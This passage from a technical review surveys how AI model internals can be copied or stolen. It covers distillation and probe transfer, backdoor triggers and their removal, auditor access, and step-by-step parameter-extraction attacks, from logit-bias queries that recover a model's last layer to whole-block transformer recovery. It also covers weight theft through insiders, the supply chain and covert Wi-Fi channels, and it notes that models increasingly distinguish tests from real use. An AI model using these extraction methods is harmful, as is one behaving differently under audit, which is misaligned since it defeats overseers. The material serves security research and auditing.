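Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the circuits of GPT-2, an early language model, with those of its student DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers. Both models had to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They measured performance as the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number given. The table shows how far performance fell when they disabled the main head for each step.

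| Step | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing similar items earlier in the text | 28% | No such head found |
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Carrying them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Working out the next number | 35% | 78% |

DistilGPT2 also did in one layer what GPT-2 did in two, and lacked a component that pushed GPT-2 towards repeating the last number. Someone who studied only DistilGPT2 would identify most of GPT-2's steps correctly, but would wrongly expect GPT-2 to collapse if one head failed.

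To compare whole models, Haskins and Adams matched each component of the teacher with the most similar one in the student and averaged

S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|),

where S is the similarity of the two components' activations, and I_T and I_S are their importance relative to the most important component in their own model. If S is 0.9 and the importances are 1 and 0.6, the pair contributes 0.54. True teacher–student pairs scored between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the models and the task. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a student of a different model, still scored 0.77, so a score in the eighties is weak evidence of shared internals. Similar performance was also a poor guide. On the number task, DistilBERT came closer to its teacher's performance than DistilGPT2 did, but scored lower, at 0.89 against 0.95.

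These students had help that most adversaries' students wouldn't have. They learned from their teachers' full probabilities, and Nvidia had made the student in the highest-scoring pair by removing layers from its teacher. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) went further and trained students to match the activations in chosen parts of the teacher, which it describes as the first attempt to pass on a specific mechanism. This requires reading the teacher's activations, which an adversary with black-box access can't do.

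A distilled model's internals may come more from its own base model than from its teacher. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen models before and after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for two models and shows how strongly each model uses them. Most of the 32,768 features were about equally strong before and after. A few, including some for self-correction and checking calculations, belonged mainly to the distilled model. Switching off such features made that model much less likely to write words like "wait", but hardly affected the base model. R1 may well have similar features, since the distilled models learned these behaviours from its text, but Baek and Tegmark didn't examine R1.

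Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to students that DeepSeek had distilled from them. Distillation had rotated the relevant direction by 30–35 degrees, but the probes' AUC (the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) changed by at most 0.011 on one set of test prompts and 0.042 on another. A 35-degree rotation alone should leave cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation between the two groups. On the first set, 88–98% remained, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores. The probe for the largest model had the highest AUC even though Tsatsos stored that model at 4 bits per weight, so a heavily compressed stolen copy may be good enough for simple probes.

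The same method wouldn't work between these students and R1, because R1's hidden vectors have 7,168 entries and the students' have at most 5,120, so a student's probe doesn't fit. Equal lengths wouldn't be enough. Tsatsos cites experiments by Anthropic researchers on models with hidden triggers. Directions that revealed the triggers carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

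### Moving directions between models

Researchers can translate a direction from one model to another, but they need both models' activations. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) moved safety-related directions between models. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to harmful tool calls, such as filtering job applicants by the income of their neighbourhood. They ran a small model and a larger relative on the same harmless inputs, and fitted a matrix W that predicts the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. They then translated a direction d from the small model to the larger one by computing Wd and rescaling it to length 1.

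The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the rate of harmful tool calls.

| Larger model | Direction moved from the small model | Direction found in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.5 | 76.8 |

Random directions changed the rates by at most 1.6 points, so the moved directions did carry something over, but it is less clear what. In Llama, a direction computed from shuffled labels added 46.5 points, more than the moved direction did, though those two figures aren't directly comparable because the steering strengths differed between the columns.

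An adversary who has only a student can't use this method to learn about the original, because fitting W requires the original's activations. If they had the original, they could look for the direction there without the student.

### What only the original can reveal

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase. If the trigger is three random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it is one of 10¹⁵ possible combinations. Someone who distils the model without knowing the trigger will almost certainly never see the behaviour, and the student will have nothing to find. (The exception is a student built on the teacher's own base, which can inherit a backdoor through subliminal learning.)

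With the original weights, a trigger's effect can be easy to isolate. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that deleting one direction per layer largely removed backdoors, even when developers had planted them by training all the weights. Overall behaviour barely changed, although two of the three models became slightly more likely to give harmful responses. But the method computes the direction from responses with and without the trigger, so its user must already have examples of the triggered behaviour. The Anthropic experiments didn't need such examples, because they computed a direction from contrasting prompts that didn't include the trigger. However, they used models that researchers had backdoored, and a trigger that somebody wanted to keep hidden might be harder to detect.

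Kim and colleagues note that deleting a single internal direction disables refusals in some chat models. An adversary can do this to any model they hold, including a student. But Tsatsos cites recent work showing that how a model computes refusals depends on how its developer trained it after pretraining. An adversary may therefore learn little about how the original refuses from a student's refusal direction.

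The original weights also contain traces of the data that shaped them. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, started from a base model with weights θ₀ and a fine-tuned version with weights θ_f. Training on a document x would push the base weights in some direction u(x), the negative gradient of the error. Their method searches a large collection of public text for documents whose combined push points from the base to the fine-tuned model, by maximising

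Σ u(x)·(θ_f − θ₀).

For instance, if fine-tuning moved two weights by (2, 1), a document that pushes them by (1, 0) scores 2 and one that pushes them by (−1, 0) scores −2. Choosing the highest-scoring documents would select many near-duplicates, so the method adds documents one at a time, accounting for those already chosen.

Morris and colleagues chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages in this way, had the fine-tuned model label them, and trained a new classifier on the labelled passages. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy.

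| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen from the weights | The real fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopaedia categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The weights contained useful information about the training data, but the method found only substitutes for that data. On the news task, vocabulary overlap with the real data rose only from 82% to 85%. The method did better when the collection it searched included some of the real documents, so an adversary who suspects that a company used certain public material could learn more by searching a collection that includes it.

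This method is an exception to the rule that a rotated copy is enough. Subtracting θ₀ from θ_f compares weights position by position, so rotating only one model would swamp the small changes from fine-tuning. The adversary also needs both sets of weights, which is easiest when a company has fine-tuned a public model. Some training data can be recovered without the weights, because language models sometimes recite passages from it and anyone with black-box access can try to make them do so.

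### Why auditors want access to internals

Like these adversaries, auditors have to examine the original model, because findings about a student may not apply to it. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and can't study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. The model's own explanations don't solve these problems, because they often don't match how it reached an answer.

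One of their examples is sycophancy, where a model adapts its answers to please the user. An auditor might want to know whether a model treats conservatives and liberals differently. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect cases where it doesn't. If no classifier could identify the user's stated politics from the model's hidden vectors, that would be much stronger evidence of equal treatment, because the model couldn't act on information it didn't carry forward.

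The case for access to a model's weights has grown stronger since Casper and colleagues made it in 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use than it was.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit should at least include black-box testing. Such testing works on any kind of model and carries less risk of leaks. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but that is true only if the model behaves the same way when it is being tested. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, claiming that there would always be better methods than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

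In practice, internal methods can also be less informative than they seem. Tsatsos compared probes with a classifier that saw only the text of the prompt. On prompts where harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, contained alarming words, the probes had an AUC of 0.88–0.93 and the text classifier 0.73. On a second set from other sources, the probes' AUC fell to 0.67–0.84 and the text classifier's to 0.64. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The sycophancy test has a related weakness, because a linear probe that finds nothing may have missed information stored in a more complicated form.

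Auditors still need to test behaviour, and they can answer many questions, such as how often a system makes a certain error, with little else. Access to internals matters most for finding hidden triggers and suppressed abilities, which ordinary queries are likely to miss.

An auditor can have this access without taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues suggest offering de facto white-box access through an API, perhaps after auditors have developed their methods on a mock model. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the owner's premises, under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

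An API for auditors can still leak the weights if it returns too much. Suppose it shows the vector x that enters a matrix W and the vector y = Wx that comes out. If x has 4,096 entries, the auditor can collect 4,096 independent examples, put the inputs side by side in a table X and the outputs in a table Y, and compute

W = YX⁻¹.

Since every token supplies one example, a single long document could be enough for this kind of reconstruction, apart from rounding errors. Casper and colleagues warn about this risk. It is safer to return only results. For example, the auditor could submit labelled prompts, and the owner's server could train a probe on them and report its accuracy. Tsatsos needed only 450 prompts for this, so it would take very little computing. But the auditor would have to trust that the owner had run the test on the right model.

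## Recovering parameters from a model's answers

Distillation uses a model's answers as training examples. An adversary can also treat the answers as equations and try to solve for the model's parameters, because the model uses those parameters to calculate each answer. Researchers have recovered the parameters of one layer of some commercial language models and of whole networks of simpler, smaller kinds. In 2026, researchers also did this for small artificial versions of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

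### The last layer of a language model

The last layer of a language model multiplies a hidden vector h by a matrix W to produce the logits z:

z = W·h.

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of h. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so most combinations of logits can never occur. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, 4,096 hidden entries determine 32,000 logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this restriction on the logits to recover W from a model's answers.

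Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden vector with two entries, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The table shows what happens inside the model for three prompts, but an outsider sees only the logits.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The logits for C equal those for B minus those for A. The logits for any further prompt will also be a combination of those for A and B, because any hidden vector with two entries is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). In general, if Q is a table whose columns are the lists of logits, and H is a table whose columns are the hidden vectors, then Q = W·H. The rank of Q, which is its number of independent columns, can't exceed the number of columns in W. With enough varied prompts, the rank equals the hidden dimension, which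 is 2 here.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. Singular value decomposition handles this by writing Q as U·Σ·Vᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how much Q varies along each direction. For the three prompts above, the singular values are 8.9, 4.0 and 0. Rounding would turn the 0 into a tiny number, so the attacker would look for the sharp drop after 4.0. When Carlini's team tried this on the open model Pythia-1.4B, the number of sizeable singular values rose with the number of prompts but stopped at 2,048, the true hidden dimension.

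The same decomposition gives the attacker the layer itself, apart from one unknown matrix. The directions with sizeable singular values span the same space as the columns of W, so if the attacker keeps only those directions,

U·Σ = W·G

for some invertible matrix G. In the example, the logits for A and B already form such a product, with the two hidden vectors as the columns of G. The outsider doesn't know G and so can't work out the individual entries of W. But they do know what every candidate for W has in common. The third token's logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. (G is another symmetry, since replacing W by W·G and h by G⁻¹·h leaves every logit unchanged.)

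Commercial APIs didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. A token's log-probability y is its logit minus a constant that all tokens share. An attacker could therefore add a large bias B to four tokens, which lifted them into the top five beside the usual favourite R, and subtract to remove the constant:

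z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

For instance, if B is 20 and the log-probabilities of token i and the favourite are −1 and −18, token i's true logit is 17 − 20 = −3 relative to the favourite's. Each query gives four logits, so a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. The queries were only a few tokens long, which kept the price down. The attack worked even without any probabilities, by adjusting the biases until the top token changed, but it needed about 15 times as many queries per logit.

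| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions. For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole layer and found it nearly identical to the real one after choosing the best G. They didn't recover the other three layers, to protect the weights, and they kept the GPT-3.5 dimensions secret at OpenAI's request. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same weakness independently and, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5-turbo, at a cost of under $1,000.

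Finlayson and colleagues also showed that one full list of logits can identify the model that produced it. The toy model above could never output (1, 2, 4, 0), because the third number isn't the sum of the first two. Someone who has recorded such relations for a model can check whether an output came from it, or notice that the owner has changed the last layer.

The layer makes up about 2% of LLaMA 7B (131 million numbers) and 0.4% of LLaMA 65B (262 million). For LLaMA 7B, the unknown G has another 16.8 million numbers. If the owner stores W in 4 or 8 bits, an attacker might in principle find the one G that turns every entry into a permitted value, but that search is NP-hard in general. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to reach the layer before it, because non-linear functions separate the two. OpenAI and Google have since changed their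 APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The method is more useful against a company that puts its own last layer on a public model. An outsider can then run the public part to get the hidden vectors and solve for the last layer's weights, W, without the unknown matrix G. Carlini and colleagues credit Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues with an attack of this kind in 2021.

### Finding a neuron from its kink

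To recover the layers before the last one, an attacker has to deal with the non-linear functions, which make recovery possible in a ReLU network. Consider 6·ReLU(x − 2) again. An attacker who can only query it might measure the slope near x = 0 and near x = 10, using two nearby inputs each time, and get 0 and 6. The slope must change somewhere in between. If there is only one kink, it is where the lines y = 0 and y = 6x − 12 meet, at x = 2. A query there returns 0, as predicted.

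To test whether a point x lies on a kink, the attacker computes the second difference

f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2·f(x)

for a small step δ. On a straight stretch it is zero. For example, at x = 5 with δ = 0.1, it is 18.6 + 17.4 − 36 = 0. At the kink, it is 0.6 + 0 − 0 = 0.6, which is the change in slope times δ.

When a neuron has more than one input, the second difference also gives their relative weights. The kink of 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) is the line where 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. At the point (1, 0.5) on this line, a step of 0.1 in x₁ gives a second difference of 0.6, and a step of 0.1 in x₂ gives 0.8, so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4, apart from their signs. Taking both steps together gives 1.4, which is the sum of 0.6 and 0.8 rather than their difference, 0.2, so the two weights have the same sign. The position of the line then determines the bias. Other neurons rarely interfere, because at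 a typical point on one neuron's kink all the others are on straight stretches and add nothing to the second difference.

The attacker still doesn't know whether the neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 or its negative, since both have the same kink. In one dimension, for instance,

6·ReLU(x − 2) = 6·ReLU(2 − x) + 6x − 12.

The neurons ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(2 − x) bend at the same place by the same amount, and the straight line 6x − 12 could come from the rest of the network. With a single neuron, the attacker can see which side is flat. But in a layer with hundreds of neurons, neither side looks flat because some of the other neurons are active on both sides.

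### From one neuron to a whole network

Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov extended this idea to ReLU networks of any depth in 2020. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* that research on the problem dates back to 1991, but that earlier methods for making functionally equivalent copies of such networks handled only one or two hidden layers.

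The 2020 attack recovers one layer at a time. Once the attacker has the first layer's weights and signs, they can calculate its output for any input and then look for kinks that come from the second layer. However, they can't choose the second layer's inputs freely. At any point some first-layer neurons output zero, so the second-layer weights attached to them have no effect. The attacker therefore has to find several points on the same neuron's kink, recover some of the weights at each, and merge the results. Small errors carry over into deeper layers, and a single wrong sign can make the rest of the attack fail.

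For some networks, finding the signs took the most computation. The 2020 method could determine them efficiently if the layers didn't expand the data into more dimensions, but otherwise it tried every combination of signs. A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion.

Chen and colleagues describe the neuron wiggle, a faster technique that Canales-Martínez and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker starts at the target neuron's kink and changes the input slightly, in a direction that moves the target by Δ and every other neuron in its layer by only about Δ/√d, where d is the number of neurons in the layer. If d is 100, the other 99 neurons contribute 99·(Δ/10)² = 0.99Δ² to the squared size of the change in the layer's output. On the side where the target is active, it adds another Δ², so the change has size √1.99·Δ = 1.41Δ. On the other side, the ReLU blocks the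 target and the size is 0.99Δ. The model's output therefore usually changes more on the active side, and the attacker identifies that side by taking a vote over many points on the kink.

This technique made the time needed for some expanding networks polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. But Chen and colleagues note that the vote often gets the signs of a few neurons wrong, and that sampling more points doesn't reliably correct them. The attacker then has to guess those signs by brute force, which is practical only if there are few of them.

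Other researchers have extended the attack to deeper networks and more kinds of model. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Deep*, developed an end-to-end attack on deep ReLU networks, and Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, applied the approach to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) found a way to attack networks whose activation functions bend gradually with no sharp kink, such as GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models. Their method relies on these functions being nearly straight outside a narrow curved region.

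Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Jiashuo Liu, Ruijie Ma and colleagues removed that assumption for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Each neuron in a convolutional layer responds to a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. The attacker can work out the layer's design from the size of the patches and the distance between them. Their method correctly identified the architecture of every network they tested.

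### When the attacker sees only labels

The attacks described so far use the network's raw numerical output, which many services don't provide. But a kink can also appear in the boundary between two labels. Suppose a classifier with inputs x and y answers "high" if y is greater than 6·ReLU(x − 2) and "low" otherwise. The boundary is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 6.

An attacker who sees only labels can find the boundary between "high" and "low" by starting with one point of each label and querying the midpoint between them. They then replace whichever point has the same label as the midpoint, and repeat. Each query halves the distance between the points, so 40 queries shrink it by a factor of about a trillion. The attacker can then follow the boundary until it bends. The bend at x = 2 is the same kink that the second difference would have revealed.

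Researchers first recovered networks' parameters from labels in 2024. In 2025, a team including Carlini published a method that it said ran in polynomial time. *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) then gave a method for recovering some deeper layers, also in polynomial time.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) argues that the 2025 method relies on assumptions that become less realistic in deeper layers. To satisfy them, the attacker needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the depth of the layer. If each additional layer required ten times as many queries, for example, the tenth layer would take a billion times as many as the first. The paper's own method, cross-layer extraction, greatly reduces the number of queries by using interactions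 between neurons in different layers instead of recovering each deep neuron separately.

Large models have dozens of layers, so a method that needs exponentially more queries as the number of layers grows would be useless against them, even if it handled wide layers well.

### Recovering a transformer block

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why attacks on ReLU networks didn't work on commercial language models:

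- The models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't make the tiny changes that a second difference requires.
- Their non-linear functions are usually not ReLUs.
- They contain attention and other components that the attacks couldn't handle.
- They are far larger than any network researchers had recovered.
- Their outputs have limited precision.

Research since then has made progress on the functions, the components and the precision, but much less on the tokens and the size.

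A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. An attacker can choose inputs that make an attention layer's parameters easy to solve for, even though the layer has no kinks to look for.

In a simple example, the model is a single attention head and each token is one number. The head gives a token u the score s·q·u, where q is the last token in the sequence. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs c times the weighted average of the tokens. The attacker wants to find s and c, whose true values are 0.5 and 2.

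The attacker first sends the sequence (4, 0). Since the last token is 0, both scores are 0 and both weights are 0.5. The average is 2 and the output is 4, so c must be 2. Next they send (3, 1) and receive 4.924. Dividing by c gives an average of 2.462, which means that the weight on the token 3 is 0.731 and the weight on the token 1 is 0.269. The logarithm of the ratio of two weights equals the difference between their scores:

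ln(0.731 / 0.269) = 1.0 = s·1·3 − s·1·1 = 2s.

So s is 0.5. In a real head, s and c are matrices. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that a number of queries proportional to the square of the model's width is enough to find a single head's parameters exactly.

Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a complete block with several heads. The components of a block are harder to separate than a lone head, because the attacker sees only what comes out after the feed-forward network. The block also rescales the data before each component (normalisation) and adds each component's input to its output (a residual connection). Their attack has four stages:

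1. The attacker sends sequences that end in a zero token. As in the example, this makes all the scores zero and reveals the combined effect of the heads' value matrices, which play the role of c.
2. They send single tokens. A lone token always has a weight of 1, so the attacker can calculate what enters the feed-forward network and then recover that network. If it uses ReLUs, they look for kinks. If it uses SwiGLU, a smooth design common in recent language models, they measure its curvature.
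3. They send longer sequences and work backwards through the recovered feed-forward network to find what the attention layer produced. One answer may not settle this, so they also send each sequence with every number negated, which reverses the attention output but leaves the weights unchanged. They then separate the heads.
4. They adjust all the recovered numbers together until the reconstructed block matches the collected answers as closely as possible.

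Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on blocks with random weights and between 2,128 and 1,049,088 parameters. It succeeded in all 72 runs. They repeated the tests with four number formats, because a block that calculates with fewer bits gives less precise answers. The errors below are relative to the size of the true values. The last column covers only the two largest designs.

| Number format | Bits per number | Largest error in the outputs | Largest error in a recovered attention head |
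|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 32 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 16 | 0.11% | 0.15% |
| BF16 | 16 | 0.82% | 1.2% |

Language models often store their parameters in BF16, a 16-bit format. An error of 1.2% is too large for a bit-exact copy, but it is close to the error that simple rounding to 8 bits introduces. A copy this accurate would probably be good enough for fine-tuning and most interpretability work.

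The largest blocks took 0.26–0.47 queries per parameter, compared with more than five for the smallest. One query could determine more than one parameter because each answer was a vector of 256 numbers. For the block with 1,049,088 parameters, 268,088 queries returned 68.6 million numbers, or about 65 per parameter.

The attack requires extensive access. The attacker must know the architecture and all its dimensions, be able to send any numbers as "tokens", and receive the full output vector for the last token. The block has no positional encoding, so it doesn't account for token order. Trained weights might also behave differently from random ones.

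Zheng and colleagues compare their work with a method that Lin, Ma and colleagues published in November 2026. That method recovers several layers at once, scaling the inputs up or down to separate the layers' contributions. It also allows for rotary positional encodings, which many language models use, but it needs the final vectors for all the tokens and calculations in 128-bit precision. The table compares both settings with what a customer of a commercial model typically has.

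| | Zheng and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Typical commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | One block | Several | Dozens or more |
| What the attacker can send | Any vectors | Any vectors | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| Positional encoding | None | Rotary, known to the attacker | Usually rotary |
| What the attacker receives | Full vector for the last token | Full vectors for all tokens | Text, sometimes a few probabilities |
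| Precision | 16 to 64 bits | 128 bits | 16 bits or fewer |
| Weights | Random, up to 1 million | Small synthetic models | Trained, billions or more |

Each attack relaxes some of the other's assumptions, but no attack yet relaxes all of them. Needing the full output vector may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because an attacker who had recovered the last layer as W·G and could see all the logits could solve for the final hidden vector, up to the unknown G. They still couldn't see what had entered the last block, because every earlier block would have changed the input first.

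### High agreement without the right parameters

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) show in *Extraction meets Distillation* that an attacker who can't see the original's weights can't judge success by how often the copy and the original agree. They attacked small classifiers with four hidden layers, some trained on artificial clusters of points and some on photographs. After recovering as many neurons' weights as they could, they fitted the rest of the copy to the original's labels. The table counts a neuron as recovered if they found its weights up to a common factor, which can be negative. Leaky ReLU is a variant of ReLU that lets through a small fraction of each negative value.

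| Classifier | Neurons recovered | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, ReLU | 20 of 32 | 99.3% |
| Clusters, ReLU | 139 of 256 | 100% |
| Clusters, leaky ReLU | 226 of 256 | 100% |
| Photographs, ReLU | 499 of 832 | 56.4% |
| Photographs, leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 58.3% |

The copy with 139 recovered neurons agreed perfectly with the original, even though none of those neurons came from the original's last hidden layer. The copy with 97% of its neurons recovered disagreed with the original on four in ten photographs. In another 40 runs on the smallest cluster classifiers, agreement ranged from 98.9% to 99.9% on 5,000 new inputs.

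Copies still agreed closely with the original models when many of their parameters were wrong. In one experiment, Biswas and colleagues worked out the neurons' signs without consulting the original models' weights and got only 46% of them right, about as many as random guessing would. The finished copies still agreed with the originals 99.7% of the time on average.

Most of the agreement came from fitting the output layer to the original's labels. For one 256-neuron network, this step alone raised agreement from 14% to 100%. The clusters were probably so easy to tell apart that many different sets of neurons would have worked. Ordinary distillation, with no recovered neurons, also reached 100% on that network.

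Agreement was much lower on unusual inputs. On points spread more widely than the data, the copy with 139 recovered neurons agreed with the original 43% of the time and the distilled copy 33%. For the smallest ReLU network, however, the distilled copy did better, by 33% to 22%, so agreement on unusual inputs does not reliably distinguish recovery from imitation.

The number of recovered neurons also overstates what a real attacker could achieve, because the software read the original's gradients, hidden activations and true weights. In the leaky ReLU tests, it also chose which candidate neurons to keep by comparing them with the real ones. When Biswas and colleagues turned off one of these aids, a measure of how close the two leading labels were, the number of neurons recovered from a 256-neuron ReLU network fell from 142 to 24. Even with all the aids, finding the kinks took 0.7 million to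 12 million label queries per run for networks of 32 to 256 neurons.

### The distance to a commercial model

If the attack on a transformer block worked on a whole commercial model with a trillion parameters, it would take 300 billion queries at 0.3 queries per parameter. That is nearly 19,000 times the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in the distillation campaigns against Claude. At 1,000 queries a second, the attack would take nine and a half years.

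The ratio would probably be lower for a real model, because a wider block returns more numbers per query. A large model could plausibly have blocks with a width of 8,192, 64 heads and a feed-forward width of 28,672. For a block of that size, Zheng and colleagues' formula for the number of queries at each stage gives about 0.03 queries per parameter, which would reduce the total to 3 × 10¹⁰ queries. Nobody has tried the attack at this width, but the estimate suggests that the number of queries isn't the main obstacle.

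The bigger problem is that queries limit both the input and the output. A customer can't send an input halfway between two tokens, so they can't take the tiny steps these attacks need. They also get much less information back. A vector of 256 16-bit numbers carries up to 4,096 bits, while one sampled token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits.

This limits any attack that relies on sampled text. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each can hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 17 bits per token, an attacker would need about a trillion tokens to determine them all exactly, even if every token carried as much information as possible. Ordinary text is far more predictable, so each token carries much less information. An approximate copy would need fewer bits, but the attacker would still have to solve for the parameters, and no one has shown how to do that from text.

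Recovery becomes much easier if a service exposes its intermediate results. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that use cryptography to hide the customer's input from the server and the weights from the customer. To save computing, some of these systems let the customer see internal activations in shuffled order. Li and colleagues aligned the shuffled activations and then recovered close approximations of the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia-70m for about $1 in queries. Pythia-70m has about 70 times as many parameters as the largest block that Zheng and colleagues attacked. Hiding intermediate values therefore protects a model more than having many parameters does.

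Small classifiers are at much greater risk than language models. If a company offers a small ReLU network that accepts any numerical input and returns precise scores, an attacker may be able to recover a functionally equivalent copy and use its gradients to attack the original.

Attacks on transformers are also advancing quickly. In 2024, researchers could recover only the last layer, but by the end of 2026 they could recover a complete block in the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues disclose that AI assistants helped with their proofs and software, so further progress may come faster. For now, an adversary who needs most of the parameters of a large commercial model can't compute them from its answers and has to steal the stored weights.

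## Stealing stored weights, whole or compressed

A model's weights are ordinary data, so anyone who can read the file can copy it. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 3.6 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. But the owner can't lock the only copy in a safe, because every machine that trains or runs the model needs the weights.

### Where the weights are

| Place | What a thief would find there | Why it is exposed |
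|---|---|---|
| Storage | The finished model, older versions, and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | One stolen login may open several models |
| Training cluster | The newest model, unfinished and spread over many chips | Many engineers and programs need access |
| Inference servers, which answer customers | Complete working copies, often in several data centres | They constantly exchange data with the outside world |
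| Customers' devices and outside hosts | Small models, or larger ones that a customer has fine-tuned | The owner doesn't control the machine |

An insider, such as an employee or contractor, may already have permission to read the weights and be able to carry them out on a drive. An outsider has to break in over the network, for example with a stolen password, and then send the data out. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against insiders and criminal gangs, while others have made no public commitment. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls defence against such attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report of 6 December, security assessments found that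 OpenAI and Anthropic don't have enough protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks.

An attacker can also go through the supply chain by compromising a company that the owner depends on, such as a cloud provider or chip manufacturer. The owner can lose the weights this way even if its own systems are secure.

Finally, attackers can target the hardware. A chip's power use, electromagnetic radiation and timing all depend on the numbers it is processing, so someone who measures them can sometimes work out the weights. Other attacks deliberately cause faults in the chip or read it through its built-in test circuits. Most of these attacks require the attacker to physically have the device.

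Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, removed that requirement by combining hardware leakage with a supply-chain attack. They assumed that a dishonest designer or manufacturer had altered a device's chip to broadcast the model's weights as the device used Wi-Fi. A receiver within range could then collect them. If a model has n weights of b bits each, and each Wi-Fi frame (a unit of transmission) leaks B bytes, the whole model takes

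n·b / (8B)

frames. Their hardware leaked one byte per frame. They tested it on four small models, including image classifiers and an object detector, and the largest took less than two hours over a fast, stable connection. Radio interference corrupted some bits, but the models could tolerate some errors without losing accuracy. When there were too many, the receiver collected the weights several times and took a majority vote.

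The prototype had no AI accelerator, the part of the chip that would normally hold the weights, so Barbaza and colleagues supplied the weights from outside. They therefore demonstrated the transmission but not the whole attack. Transmission would also be far too slow for a large model. At an illustrative 1,000 frames a second, 5 million 8-bit weights would take 83 minutes, but a trillion would take nearly 32 years.

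### How long it takes to send a model out

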